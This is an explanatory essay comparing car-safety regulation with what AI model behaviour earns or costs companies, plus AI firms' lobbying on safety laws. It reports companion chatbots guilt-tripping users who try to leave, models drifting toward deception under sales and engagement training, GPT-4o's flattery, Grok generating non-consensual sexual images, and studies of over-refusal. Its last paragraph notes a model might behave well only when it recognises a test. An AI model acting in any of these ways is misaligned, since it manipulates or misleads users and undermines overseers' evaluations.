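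NHTSA replied that it had no repeatable test for understeer and would need several years to develop one. Instead it required the equipment that corrects understeer, and it thought manufacturers were unlikely to weaken a function whose parts they had to install anyway. This was sensible, because waiting several years would have caused far more deaths than a somewhat weaker standard was likely to.

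### Automatic braking: a promise and then a law

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras, radar or other sensors to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In September 2015, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, challenged carmakers to make it standard. *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars by 2022* (Lowy, 2016) reports that when carmakers agreed six months later, 17 of the 194 most popular models on the American market had it as standard and another 71 offered it as an option.

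In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to fit automatic emergency braking to virtually all new light vehicles up to 8,500 pounds by September 2022, and to heavier ones up to 10,000 pounds by September 2025. NHTSA estimated that a rule would have taken three years longer, and IIHS expected the promise to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries in that time (IIHS, 2016).

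Safety advocates had petitioned for a rule rather than a promise, because nobody could enforce a promise. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety also said the required performance was so low that it would save few lives, if any. A braking system passed if it cut the car's speed by 10 miles per hour in a test at either 12 or 25 miles per hour, so a car approaching at 25 could pass and still hit the target at 15.

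The companies kept the promise. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla reached the target for lighter vehicles in 2018, and Audi and Volvo in 2019, according to IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019). The other companies followed, and on 2 December 2026 IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) announced that Stellantis had completed the last part by fitting the system to all its heavier pickups and vans.

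Each company could promise the feature without fearing that rivals would save money by leaving it out. After 2022 the basic feature also set hardly any car apart from its competitors, so a law requiring only that feature would have removed little competitive advantage.

The rule that Congress ordered in 2021 and NHTSA issued in April 2024 required much more. In track tests at up to 62 miles per hour, a car must not touch the vehicle ahead. It must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake automatically at up to 90 miles per hour when a collision with a vehicle is imminent. The deadline for large manufacturers was September 2029.

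### Why carmakers sued over a feature they had already fitted

On 17 January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the successor to McCurdy's association, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the rule. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), the association said it did not oppose automatic braking, on which the industry had spent more than a billion dollars. It objected to the requirement that cars avoid all contact in the tests, which it called practically impossible with available technology. It wanted something like the European standard, which accepts that the system may make a collision less severe without preventing it.

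The companies had argued in petitions, which NHTSA mostly rejected in November 2024, that their cars met the 2016 promise but that meeting the new rule could require better sensors and software and years of testing. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes one car in its 2023 research that avoided every collision except in three of five runs of the hardest test, when it hit the vehicle ahead at about 5 kilometres per hour or less. NHTSA took this as proof that the rule was feasible, especially since the car cost less than the market average and its maker had not designed it for the rule. The Alliance replied that one car passing some of the time proved very little.

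The carmakers also wanted cars to pass despite some failed runs, for example with five successes in seven, but NHTSA refused. If a car avoids the target in 99% of runs and the regulator makes 50 runs in different conditions, the chance of at least one collision is about 39%. A manufacturer would therefore need a system considerably more reliable than 99% to be confident of passing.

Another problem was false braking, in which a car stops for an obstacle that isn't there. To avoid all contact, a system must sometimes brake before a collision is certain. In one test, a pedestrian steps out from behind parked cars, and the Alliance's simulations suggested that the car would have to respond within 0.35 seconds. If the car brakes suddenly, a driver behind it might not stop in time. NHTSA planned to deal with false braking through recalls, which the Alliance called unfair. A manufacturer would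 violate the rule if its system braked too late, but could face a recall and lawsuits if it braked too readily.

NHTSA answered that the companies had offered no data showing that false braking would become more common, and that the rule included two tests for it. On pedestrians, the agency's argument was stronger than the companies'. Volkswagen and Toyota wanted the rule to allow contact at up to 10 kilometres per hour. NHTSA calculated that allowing this for pedestrians would lead each year to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate ones, three more serious ones and one more death. It valued the loss at $179 million.

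Concern about compliance cost and liability explains these objections better than concern about losing a selling point. The companies asked for lower test speeds, repeated attempts and tolerance of slight contact, all of which would make compliance easier. Toyota and Volkswagen, which petitioned separately, also make ordinary cars in huge numbers, so a small extra cost per car adds up. The 2016 promise had settled whether cars should have automatic braking, but not how well it should work.

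In late 2026 the rule was still law, but carmakers did not yet have to meet it. The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the Trump administration reviewed the rule, and it was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The extension was not yet final, despite the title of the agency's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA was still inviting comments, including on whether the rule was practicable, and the 2029 deadline stands until it finishes that process.

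NHTSA's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. Chase (2026), in *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, called the delay unnecessary because 90% of new cars already had some form of automatic braking. But "some form" includes systems that only meet the 2016 promise, so the figure doesn't show that the technology had progressed as much as the agency expected. Still, carmakers already had more than five years to comply, and the early difficulties of 2025 models are weak evidence about what carmakers could sell in 2029.

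The promise may also have reduced the pressure on the government to act. NHTSA proposed a rule only after Congress demanded one. Still, if the mandate takes effect in 2029 or later, American buyers will have had basic automatic braking at least seven years sooner than under the law alone.

### Volvo's open patent

In 1959 Volvo introduced a three-point seat belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. According to the popular story, Volvo invented the modern seat belt and got it into every car in the world by giving away the patent.

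Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had patented a belt across the lap and chest in 1955, before Volvo's engineer Nils Bohlin designed his. Bohlin's version held the body better and closed with one hand, because both straps met at a single point beside the hip. Volvo says it let any carmaker use the design for free. This is plausible, and rivals did adopt the design, but the story rests largely on Volvo's own account. Volvo also kept a reputation for safety, which lasted much longer than a patent would have.

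Free access did not create demand for seat belts. American law began requiring shoulder belts in the front outer seats in 1968, and most cars sold before then lacked them. Even afterwards, many American cars had separate lap and shoulder belts, and few people wore both. Belt use rose mainly after governments required drivers to buckle up.

If Volvo had kept its patent closed, rivals could have fought the seat belt rule for the same reason as the makers of table saws. The government required a combined lap and shoulder belt from the 1974 model year, and Volvo's American patent would have lasted until 1979, so rivals would have had to pay Volvo or design around the patent. An open patent removes that reason to resist a rule, but it doesn't give a firm a reason to want one.

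### Large buyers and insurers

A large customer can make safety profitable before the public asks for it. In 1964 Congress told the General Services Administration, which buys cars for the federal government, to set safety standards for them. The agency listed 17 items for 1967 models, including padded dashboards and safer steering columns. Building separate versions for the government would have cost extra, and carmakers soon made several of the items standard for everyone. The first national safety standards, which took effect in 1968, drew on the agency's list. The agency later ordered about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, when few private buyers would pay for the option.

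When a large buyer requires a safety feature, a firm that profits from selling a cheaper, less safe product has less reason to leave the feature out, because it would lose a large order. This works only if the buyer is big enough to affect how the firm designs its ordinary models.

Insurers have an even broader interest, because they pay for crashes whichever company made the car. When 20 carmakers promised automatic braking, the chairman of IIHS said wide use would help insurers measure its effect and consider discounts. A discount weakens the third premise by offsetting part of a safety feature's cost to the buyer. Insurers also weaken the fourth premise, because they have the money and expertise to oppose carmakers in politics and in court, as they did over airbags.

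Insurers' crash tests have probably mattered more than their discounts. NHTSA cites figures from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety showing that, in tests at 70 kilometres per hour, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary car in every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years. The institute was replacing its old test with a harder one, which now also uses a motorcycle and a truck trailer as targets. But NHTSA had proposed its own rule in 2023, so carmakers may have been preparing for both the new test and the rule.

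### Terms that make a rule easier to accept

Regulators can also lower resistance by setting a performance standard well below the best product, which leaves the leader something to advertise. The stability control rule did this, since a company could still add a system designed specifically to stop rollovers. The automatic braking rule leaves carmakers less room to stand out. NHTSA estimated the rule's benefits from the best performer in each test, and no car can do better than avoiding every collision on the track. Carmakers could still compete by reducing false braking or by handling hazards outside the tests.

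A rule that leaves firms room to compete on safety has to set a lower standard, which is why Claybrook and the carmakers wanted different things from the stability control rule. One solution is to combine a modest legal minimum with a demanding star rating, so that the law rules out the worst products while the leading firms compete for higher ratings.

A phase-in spreads the change over several years, which lets carmakers add equipment when they redesign a model anyway and gives a leader a little longer to profit from being ahead. Manufacturers had to put stability control on 55% of their 2009 models, 75% of their 2010 models and 95% of their 2011 models before the requirement covered nearly all models. Companies that moved faster earned credits they could use later. A phase-in mainly reduces the cost of compliance, so it would do little to win over a company determined to keep a selling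 point permanently.

Firms may also accept a national rule because it replaces differing local ones. This benefit was part of the bargaining over phone locks. Carmakers had begun installing recorders that store data from just before and during a crash. California passed a law about them in 2003, and other states followed. In 2006 NHTSA set one national standard for voluntarily installed recorders, and it overrode conflicting state requirements. McCurdy spoke approvingly of this to the Senate while opposing a bill that would have required an off switch. The third premise fails if avoiding many different rules is worth more to firms than whatever the national rule takes away.

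This works only when local rules are a real threat. A company that faces no state laws gains nothing from a national rule that overrides them, and a company that can get a weak national rule may use it to block stronger local ones.

### Did most safety features come without a mandate?

In the same testimony, McCurdy argued that manufacturers had introduced most significant new safety features voluntarily, including antilock brakes, stability control, side airbags and lane departure warnings. He said people who thought progress needed regulation were "living in the past", and that manufacturers "compete and seek competitive advantage" on safety. If so, the belief that safety does not sell was out of date by 2007.

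McCurdy was largely right that carmakers introduce new features. Regulators rarely invent them, and usually need cars on the road to learn whether they work. But offering a feature did not mean fitting it to every car. McCurdy said stability control was "available" on 63% of 2006 models, while NHTSA counted only 29% that had it. Many buyers either had to ask for it or could not get it in the version of the car they wanted.

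NHTSA estimated that the rule accounted for between 1,547 and 2,534 of the lives saved each year, a little over a quarter of the total, and that manufacturers' existing plans accounted for the rest. This probably overstates the market's contribution, because Congress had ordered a rollover rule in 2005 and carmakers made their plans for 2011 knowing that a mandate was likely.

The industry's case is weakest for harm to people outside the car, since a buyer gains little from protecting them, though it has one good example. In 2003 carmakers agreed to redesign SUVs and pickups so that their front structures lined up better with those of ordinary cars. McCurdy cited an institute study in which car drivers were 19% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a vehicle that met the new criteria. No company could have charged much extra for this change, but under the agreement none had to bear the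 cost alone.

Rear-view cameras are a less favourable example. NHTSA had estimated that reversing vehicles killed at least 183 people a year, many of them small children. McCurdy told the Senate that a mandate would be premature because the technology might not work. Congress ordered a rule in 2008, NHTSA finished it in 2014, and every new car needed a camera by May 2018. By then many buyers wanted cameras for parking, so companies had another reason to install them.

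Firms can even end up advertising what a rule requires. General Motors warned in the 1970s that requiring catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, could stop all its production. It then featured the converters in its 1975 advertising, according to Cooke (2017), in *Automakers’ Long List of Fights Against Progress*, an article for an advocacy group.

The market has therefore worked well for introducing safety features and spreading the ones buyers notice. Mandates have mattered most for the cheapest cars and for people outside a car, who have no say in its safety features.

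| Means | Premise weakened | Case | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ratings | 2: differences remain and become visible | Crash tests | 15 from the first American tests to stars (1979 to 1994); under 1 from Europe's first results to a four-star car (1997) |
| Evidence and wide adoption | 2: rivals are already catching up | Stability control | About 16 from first sale to the full requirement (1995 to 2011) |
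| Voluntary commitment, then law | 2, but only up to the promised level | Automatic braking | 10 to fulfil the promise (2016 to 2026); at least 13 to the rule's deadline |
| Open patent | 1 for the owner, which gives up exclusive use; rivals avoid royalties | Volvo's belt | 9 from launch to an American shoulder-belt rule (1959 to 1968) |
| Large buyers | 1: leaving out safety loses sales | Federal car purchases | About 3 from the purchasing law to national standards (1964 to 1968) |
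| Insurers | 3 through discounts; 4 through lobbying and lawsuits | Harder tests of automatic braking | 1 model year for a large improvement (2023 to 2024) |
| Standard with room to excel | 2: the leader keeps part of its lead | Stability control | Under 1 from proposal to final rule (2006 to 2007) |
| Phase-in | 3 slightly; mainly lowers cost | Stability control | 3 from the first step to the full requirement (2008 to 2011) |
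| One national rule | 3: firms avoid conflicting local rules | Crash recorders | 3 from California's law to the national rule (2003 to 2006) |

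## What AI model behaviour earns or costs its maker

The means that could work on AI companies depend on what those companies would lose under a rule. A rule on model behaviour threatens a selling point only if the behaviour wins users or revenue, and the argument's first premise is that it does. The most direct measurements concern refusals, where a model declines a user's request.

### What a refusal costs

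On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a request, see answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these contests in which the user wrote only one message. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

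Pasch counted a refusal as ethical if the stated reason was safety, law or propriety, and as technical if it was a lack of information or ability. Some answers began with an ethical or technical disclaimer but still attempted the task.

| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Answer with a technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% |
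| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. But answers with an ethical warning did as well as those without one, so voters apparently minded not getting an answer more than caution. They were more forgiving of refusals when the request was plainly sensitive, such as one about illegal activity, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the user had asked.

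These votes are a weak guide to revenue. Voters see a refusal next to another model's answer, unlike ordinary chatbot users. The requests that models refuse also tend to differ from those they answer, and Pasch did not adjust for this.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, dealt with the second problem and measured what users did next. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and grant it another time. In one set of logs, ten conversations began with an identical request for a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. Kireyev used this random variation to estimate how a refusal changes the chance that the user writes again. The main estimates also draw on less similar requests and adjust for each request's content and risk.

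The adjustment can greatly reduce the estimated effect of a refusal, because people who make risky requests often leave early whatever the model does. Users of one model, Koala-13B, were 21 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal, but the adjustment reduced that gap to about 3 points.

Kireyev could measure the effect precisely for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal cut the share of users who wrote again by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and in the other six there was no clear effect. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky requests, so the effect depends on the users as well as the model. In one group using GPT-3.5 Turbo, 78% of the follow-up messages that contained any text repeated or escalated the refused request.

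The conversations come from two free research services and mostly involve models from 2023 and 2024. Kireyev warns against applying the effect sizes to consumer products, since many of the users were enthusiasts and testers. GPT-4.1 mini, one of the newest models in the data, showed almost no effect.

The logs also don't show whether anyone stopped using the service. On a flat monthly subscription, a user who writes less costs the company less to serve, so a refusal loses money only if the user eventually cancels or switches. Some users probably do leave. Kireyev cites earlier research on a bank's chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange.

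However, only about 2.7% of the answers in Pasch's data were ethical refusals. If each one lowered the chance of another message by 10 percentage points, the average chance across all conversations would fall by less than 0.3 points. A company would gain little by refusing less often, unless its refusals mainly affected its heaviest or best-paying users.

### How the wording changes the cost

A company may be able to make a refusal less annoying without granting the request. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans rate 3,840 replies to requests that could be innocent or harmful. One request was for classic jokes, and the researchers told participants to imagine wanting them either for a light-hearted book they were compiling or to offend people.

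Participants reacted worst to a flat refusal. A partial answer, which gave general information but no usable detail, reduced negative reactions by more than half. Explaining the refusal or suggesting another topic helped less. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues tested seldom gave partial answers, and the scoring systems that developers use in training often ranked such answers last. A rule that requires refusals could therefore cost companies less if they changed how their models refuse.

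However, the partial answers in this experiment were deliberately vague while appearing cooperative, so someone with a genuine need might not realise that anything was missing. Participants also liked a full answer best even when they were imagining a harmful motive. A company therefore can't use satisfaction scores to decide which requests to refuse.

Users may even prefer a false answer to no answer. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. An explanation raised satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, still below the score for invented answers. Users will reward an invented answer if they don't recognise it as one, so a rule that made models admit ignorance could lose a company some users, even though those users would be better off.

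### Behaviour that keeps people talking

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Some earn money from advertising as well as subscriptions, so they profit directly when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye 200 times to chatbots on each of six apps. On five of them, an average of 37% of replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt about leaving so soon. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never used such pressure. It focuses on wellness and had no premium features to sell at the time.

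The researchers then tested whether the pressure worked. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. When the chatbot replied with a polite farewell, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages. When it hinted that it had one more thing to say, they sent 3.6. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in three-quarters of them the user had repeated that they wanted to leave.

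In another experiment, people who felt manipulated were more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it, and they thought the company was at greater risk of lawsuits. These tactics may therefore bring in advertising revenue now but lose subscribers later. A rule against them would probably cost PolyBuzz much more than Flourish, so the two would have reason to disagree about it.

A company's model can also develop harmful behaviour that nobody there chose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to sell products, win votes or attract engagement on social media. Another AI model played the audience, and the training reinforced whichever of two messages that audience preferred. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, yet deceptive or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons.

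The increases were often small in absolute terms. After one type of training, the Llama model beat its untrained version in 56% of sales contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In the same test, disinformation from Llama fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

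People also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, so although a simulated audience is a rough substitute for real customers, the training had taught the model something that worked on humans. If misleading claims help even slightly, a company that trains on sales figures could gain an advantage from them without planning to. It would then lose that advantage under a rule against deception, although it could hardly say so in public.

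### The protests over GPT-4o

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT for more than a year, and many users liked its warm, talkative manner. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made it flatter people excessively, although the company's tests had suggested users liked the new version. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, a more capable model.

Some users were furious when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, reports that they spoke of losing AI friends and romantic partners. Almost 6,000 people signed a petition for the model, which said they valued it "regardless of performance benchmarks". OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers. Since the company was offering these users a model that did better on tests, their reaction is unusually clear evidence that behaviour can matter more than ability to some customers.

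It is less clear how many customers felt this way. Six thousand is a tiny share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite more protests, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's appeal, since people without a subscription could not choose it. But OpenAI evidently expected to lose less from the protests than from continuing to run an old model with known problems, even though a small group of users valued it highly.

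### Permissive modes at xAI and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tried to attract users by allowing more than its rivals. Its chatbot Grok has a "Spicy mode" and looser guardrails than ChatGPT, as TechSpot notes. In 2025 xAI added companion characters, including a highly sexualised anime character called Ani.

Grok then produced sexualised images of real people without their consent, as well as illegal images of children. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* reports that users could still make non-consensual images after xAI issued a safety patch. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. It is hard to tell how much the permissive modes had earned by then, because people also subscribe to Grok for other reasons.

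Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an August 2025 interview that some features would "juice growth or revenue" but conflict with the company's long-term goal. Asked for an example, he said that OpenAI had not yet put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT, according to 404 Media.

Two months later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults. There was evidence of demand. Nolan cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5% of a market that OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier.

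OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, postponed it, and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons, based largely on reporting by the *Financial Times*:

- Engineers struggled to make models write erotica reliably without also describing illegal acts.
- The system that estimated users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate also applied to minors, 100,000 of every million could have gained access.
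- Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths.
- Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside".

The Grok scandal had also alarmed OpenAI's investors, according to Axios. One company's permissive model can therefore make the same feature less valuable to its competitors.

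Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI became stricter with younger users. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) describes a separate version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that the chatbot has feelings. OpenAI automatically moves users to it if its system judges them to be under 18.

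OpenAI's retreat from erotica shows that the product was not worth the trouble for a company that has a famous brand and wants business customers. Small makers of companion apps have much less to lose. Tracey Follows, a futurist, told Axios that she expects smaller companies to serve the market that the large ones have left. OpenAI would therefore lose little at present from a ban on AI erotica, and the ban might help it by stopping rivals from selling what it has given up. Makers of companion apps would have far more reason to fight the ban.

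### What business customers pay for

A business that uses a chatbot to serve customers may be liable for what the chatbot tells them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The sum was small, but a bank or hospital could face much larger claims.

AI companies compete for business customers partly by reducing those customers' legal risk. Since 2023 Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot products if they use the built-in content filters, so in this case the filters are part of what the customer buys. Anthropic, which describes itself as an AI safety company, markets Claude to businesses as reliable and safe. The Next Web judges that the damage to OpenAI's brand from explicit content outweighed the possible revenue, especially while OpenAI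 was trying to win large companies as customers.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence on consumers. Marketing shows what companies think will sell, but not how much buyers would pay for it. A business choosing Claude may care mostly about how well it writes code. The best test would be to see which of two equally capable models buyers choose when one is demonstrably safer and the prices differ, but the market rarely offers that choice.

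Businesses also don't necessarily want a model that refuses more. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) sent sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini and found stricter moderation in the consumer web apps than in the developer interfaces. One likely reason is that developers want to set their own limits. A retailer may want its chatbot to avoid politics, while a security firm needs one that will examine malicious code. Both want predictable behaviour, but they would object to a rule that required the same behaviour for every customer.

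### When users disagree about the better behaviour

The retailer and the security firm have different but legitimate needs, so model behaviour is partly a horizontal difference, one where buyers disagree about which version is better, as they do about the firmness of a mattress. A rule about crash protection gives every driver more of something they want, but a rule about a chatbot's manner or limits can remove a version that some people prefer. How much variety a rule removes depends on the kind of request.

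Someone who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous could be a nurse, a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, or a person thinking of suicide. Everyone with an honest purpose wants the facts to be right, so accuracy is a vertical difference, and a minimum standard for it would remove little that users value. But users need different amounts of caution. If every model had to refuse questions about doses, the nurse and the parent would lose a useful answer. Requiring a warning or a crisis line number would be a much smaller imposition, and judging by Pasch's results on disclaimers, companies would lose few users over it.

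People disagree more sharply about whether a chatbot should write erotic stories. Some adults want one that does, while a school would not buy it. Better engineering can't settle this disagreement, because it is about taste. But taste can't justify sexual images of children or of real people who never consented, because they harm someone other than the user. Banning those images would remove a hazard, whereas banning all erotic fiction would mostly remove variety. Age checks preserve the choice for adults, but they will let some minors in and keep some adults out.

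In the third case, a user wants the best argument against their own government. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models were significantly less likely to criticise regimes that restrict free expression. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals on more than 400 social issues. It found differences between companies and could detect their unannounced policy changes.

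A user who gets a refusal from one model can often try another. A uniform rule on political content would remove that option, and the government writing the rule might be the one the user wants to criticise. The case for making models alike is therefore weakest for political content. Requiring companies to publish what their models refuse would be safer, because it would help users choose between models.

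Uniform limits would also change which companies win customers. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used Chatbot Arena votes to estimate how people trade off answer quality against the chance of a refusal. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, so weaker open-source models could attract people with risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino concluded that one moderation policy for every model could increase proprietary models' market share.

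By this estimate, the companies with the strictest models could gain from a uniform rule, because it would take a selling point from their more permissive rivals. But the estimate is based on votes from people who weren't paying for either model. A rule would also be hard to enforce on open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing.

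## Which AI rules companies have fought and which they have asked for

The lobbying record only partly supports the idea that AI companies resist common rules on how their models treat users more than common rules on safety plans, tests and reports. They would have reason to do so if a model's behaviour wins customers, since most users never see the plans, tests or reports. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risk, but in 2026 it supported one that restricts how chatbots may talk to teenagers.

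### Safety plans and audits in American states

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt a plan for preventing catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons, and to have outside auditors check that they complied. It would also have made developers more likely to be liable for such harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

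Anthropic (2024) wrote in July that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety plans of this kind. Anthropic agreed that the law should require one, but wanted each company to decide what its plan contained. It asked legislators to drop a proposed state agency from the bill, to stop the state from suing over a weak plan before any harm had occurred, and to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. In return, it proposed that a developer share liability if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe.

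Legislators adopted many of these changes. In August, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain.

Anthropic wrote that the bill should encourage the company's own attitude to safety "across the industry". The argument about selling points predicts the opposite, because Anthropic markets its models as safe and should have worried about a law that made its rivals take similar precautions. One likely reason for its position is that precautions cost money, which a less careful rival could save. The bill also let each company write its own safety plan, so Anthropic could still claim to have a better one. Anthropic's amendments mostly concerned compliance costs and outside control.

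OpenAI (2024) opposed the amended bill the same day Anthropic sent its second letter. It argued that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because catastrophic risks affect national security and differing state laws would slow innovation. It suggested that states regulate deepfakes and bias in hiring instead. According to ThePrint, Google and Meta also wrote to express concern, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development.

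California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but omits the earlier bill's audit and liability provisions. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December. The table draws mainly on two surveys of company positions by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules.

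| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it | No position listed |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | No public position on the bill | No position listed, but praised the law in 2026 |
| Google | Opposed it | A trade group representing it was opposed | Trade groups with ties to it were opposed |
| Meta | Opposed it | No public position | Affiliated groups were opposed |
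| xAI | Elon Musk supported it | No public position | No public position |

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would keep advancing whether or not Congress agreed on one. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state law if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI already worked with the federal agency and had just announced that it intended to sign the European code, so under this proposal a new state law would have required little extra of it.

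OpenAI later endorsed a stricter state law. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for an independent audit every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New Safety* (2026). TechNet, a technology trade association, complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, CNHI reported. Anthropic was among those requesting amendments. But OpenAI called the result one of the strongest laws of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

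In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) described OpenAI's new position as "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. Lehane also warned against "policy creep", meaning extra provisions that would make the laws diverge. In August OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. Fortune (2026) quoted the company's stated aim of raising standards "across the industry" and an expert who suspected it also had other motives.

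OpenAI supports matching state laws because it fears having to follow different rules in different states. But in 2024 it said that states should leave the regulation of advanced models to the federal government, and that fear doesn't fully explain why its position changed. OpenAI may have given up waiting for Congress. It may also have found the newer laws easier to accept because they exposed it to fewer lawsuits.

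Other bills are some evidence that liability mattered. In April 2026 OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for certain disasters, including ones that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The companies also endorsed different versions of a Massachusetts bill. Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months and let the state attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. The version OpenAI endorsed did neither, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

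A company's letters also don't cover its executives' personal political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties for general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show they comply. While officials were drafting the code, a group of model providers sent them a confidential paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which now appears in the German parliament's lobby register. The providers objected to many of the draft's procedures for managing catastrophic risk.

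The draft would have given outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings. The providers called this a "red line" because it could expose the model to theft. They wanted evaluators to test models only through the kind of interface paying developers use, and to have no right to publish the results. They also asked the drafters to remove re-evaluations every six months and an assessment of whether each company was following its own safety plan.

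Some of these objections concern cost, and the one about theft is reasonable, since a stolen model could be misused without any safeguards. But limiting evaluators to the ordinary interface makes some dangers harder to find. For example, an evaluator who can examine a model's internal workings is more likely to notice if it behaves well only because it recognises a test.

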